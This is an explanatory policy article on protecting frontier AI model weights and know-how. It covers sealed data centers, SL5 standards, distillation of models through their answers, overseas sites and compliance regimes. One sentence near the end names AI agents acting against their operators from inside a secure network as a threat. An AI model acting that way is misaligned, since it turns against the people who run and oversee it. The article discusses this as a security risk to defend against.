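A sealed site cannot run a popular chatbot, and for a company that makes its money selling access to models, that may be a bigger obstacle than the cost of construction.

The SL5 Task Force answered that a laboratory would use the site for internal research first. That looks more realistic now than when RAND published its benchmarks. By late 2026 leading laboratories were reportedly holding back their strongest models, and OpenAI had isolated its riskiest work on Astra from the internet.

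A sealed site suits a model that stays inside the company. But a laboratory may hold a model back because it isn't sure the model is safe to release, rather than because research is the model's best use. It will then want to sell the model once it has fixed the problem, which requires copies of the weights at commercial sites. The secure building will have protected the weights for only a few months, though those months could matter a great deal if competitors are less than a year behind.

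A sealed site also hampers internal research, which depends on fast experiments, and the draft's ban on network links between enclaves limits how large a training run can be. The case for a sealed site is strongest when a model is valuable for research, dangerous if stolen and not about to go on sale.

Government agencies are the other natural users. They already work on isolated networks, and Amazon opened an air-gapped cloud for Top Secret work in 2014. The new capacity Amazon has announced is for government customers only. If agencies pay for most of the early secure sites, they will also decide what the sites are for, and protecting a company's unreleased model may not be a priority.

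### Know-how in people's heads

RAND's study of algorithmic insights, or know-how, shows how much a rival could gain without stealing the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance fell by half about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer two years behind would need eight times as much computing power to match the leader. Stealing the missing methods could let that developer catch up without more chips.

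A cap on outgoing data does almost nothing to protect such methods. Under RAND's example limit, a thief would need 20 years to send out a full copy of a 2 TB model, but only about ten seconds to send a ten-page description of a new training method. Specialists consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered attacks through people highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Employees can also give away a method by accident, for example in a conference talk.

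The team's main remedy is compartmentalization. If each researcher knows only part of a method, a spy has to recruit several people to steal all of it. At the top two levels, laboratories would also need shielded, separate workspaces, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. These rules would probably harm research more than a guarded server hall would, because they affect how people talk to each other all day.

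A company can protect its weights and its know-how at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2 because it thinks the weights are the more likely target. That seems a sensible compromise for now. Know-how also loses value as others discover the same methods, and a thief who has it still needs chips and time to train a model. But someone who steals the weights can learn some of the methods by studying them.

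### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, one of the threats in NIST's July draft, means training an imitation of a model on that model's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of the Chinese company DeepSeek doing this. If a site sends out a million words a second, a customer who bought a thousandth of that output would collect about 86 million words a day.

A site that never serves the public largely prevents this. A company that runs a public service has to rely on other measures, such as limiting how much each customer can ask, looking for groups of accounts that behave alike, and hiding the model's reasoning. None of these depends on where the servers are or how secure the building is. Their effect is limited because an attacker can spread the questions over thousands of accounts, and the company still has to give its customers useful answers.

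Protecting the weights is still useful even if attackers can distill the model. A distilled copy usually lacks some of the original's abilities, and the attacker has to pay to train it, while the original weights work immediately and are easier to modify. But distillation makes a secure site less valuable for a model that is already on sale. A laboratory can undermine a sealed site in a similar way by training a smaller public model on the secret model's answers, which gives the public model some of the secret model's abilities.

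### Sites abroad

US companies also build AI data centers in other countries, where the host government controls the land, the police and usually the power supply. Federal leases and guarded military land do not protect these sites. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly target data centers to harm their rivals.

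The United States builds to SCIF standards abroad for its own agencies, but doing so is expensive. The Army Corps formula gives a premium of 290 to 510 percent for a large secure building overseas, compared with 150 to 270 percent at home. Most of the difference is security labor, because Americans have to watch the construction and may have to travel to the site for months.

A company could instead keep the weights of its best models in the United States and serve foreign customers over the network, with only older or weaker models abroad. Answers would arrive slightly later, but most chatbot users would hardly notice. However, some foreign governments want the computing done in their own countries, and a company that has spent billions on a site there will be tempted to run its best model on it. A security rule that covers only American buildings would leave that choice to the company,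 so the rule has to apply wherever the weights are kept.

AI agents that act against their operators from inside a secure network are a separate threat that the rules for classified buildings were not written to handle.

### Who could make companies comply?

RAND returned to the question of incentives in 2025. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven US programs that make companies follow security rules, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that a program needs capable leadership, clear requirements, a way to check compliance and a way to enforce it. When any of these is weak, companies comply less and leave more gaps. They then compared four ways to improve security at AI developers:

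| Approach | Who would run it | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department, created by Congress | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | An AI extension of FedRAMP | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of companies | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
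| Self-regulation with government help | Each company | Low | Low | None |

These ratings are the team's own judgments, but the pattern makes sense because a program that companies can leave has to be easy enough for them to stay. Mitch and colleagues expect only mandatory standards to be strict enough to defend against attacks by foreign states. Under that approach, developers of high-risk models would register them and submit security plans. Officials would inspect the sites and try to break in, and they could fine a company or suspend its operations.

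Most proposals for secure data centers rely on weaker arrangements. A lease on federal land or a Pentagon contract works like the authorization program. The SL5 draft is self-regulation, though it would become more like industry certification if outside auditors checked the sites and a consortium could expel companies that failed.

Ladish doubts that any voluntary arrangement would reach SL5. He thinks ordinary business incentives could take companies to SL3 and perhaps a few to SL4. A mandatory standard would keep companies that pay for SL5 from falling behind their American competitors, though not behind foreign ones. It could also shut out smaller developers, even though those whose models are far behind the frontier do not need SL5. Mitch and colleagues would address this by matching the requirements to each company's risk and resources.

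Enforcement also requires inspectors, who are already scarce. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* reports doubts about whether there are enough certified assessors for the roughly 80,000 defense contractors that need the Pentagon's mid-level cybersecurity certification. There are far fewer frontier developers, so inspectors' skill should matter more than their number. An assessor who can check a contractor's password policy may not be able to judge whether a site would withstand a year of attacks by a foreign intelligence service.

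Ladish argues that the government has the best attackers, who can do things a private testing firm legally can't, such as planting a spy among a company's staff. He thinks technology companies have the best defenders, and notes that the NSA and FBI have both been hacked. He therefore wants a partnership in which the government tests and screens while companies do most of the engineering. Some of this could happen voluntarily, and Trump's June 2026 memorandum on national security AI already allows joint red-team exercises. But a company that fails such a test can keep the site open unless a law or contract gives someone else the power to close it.
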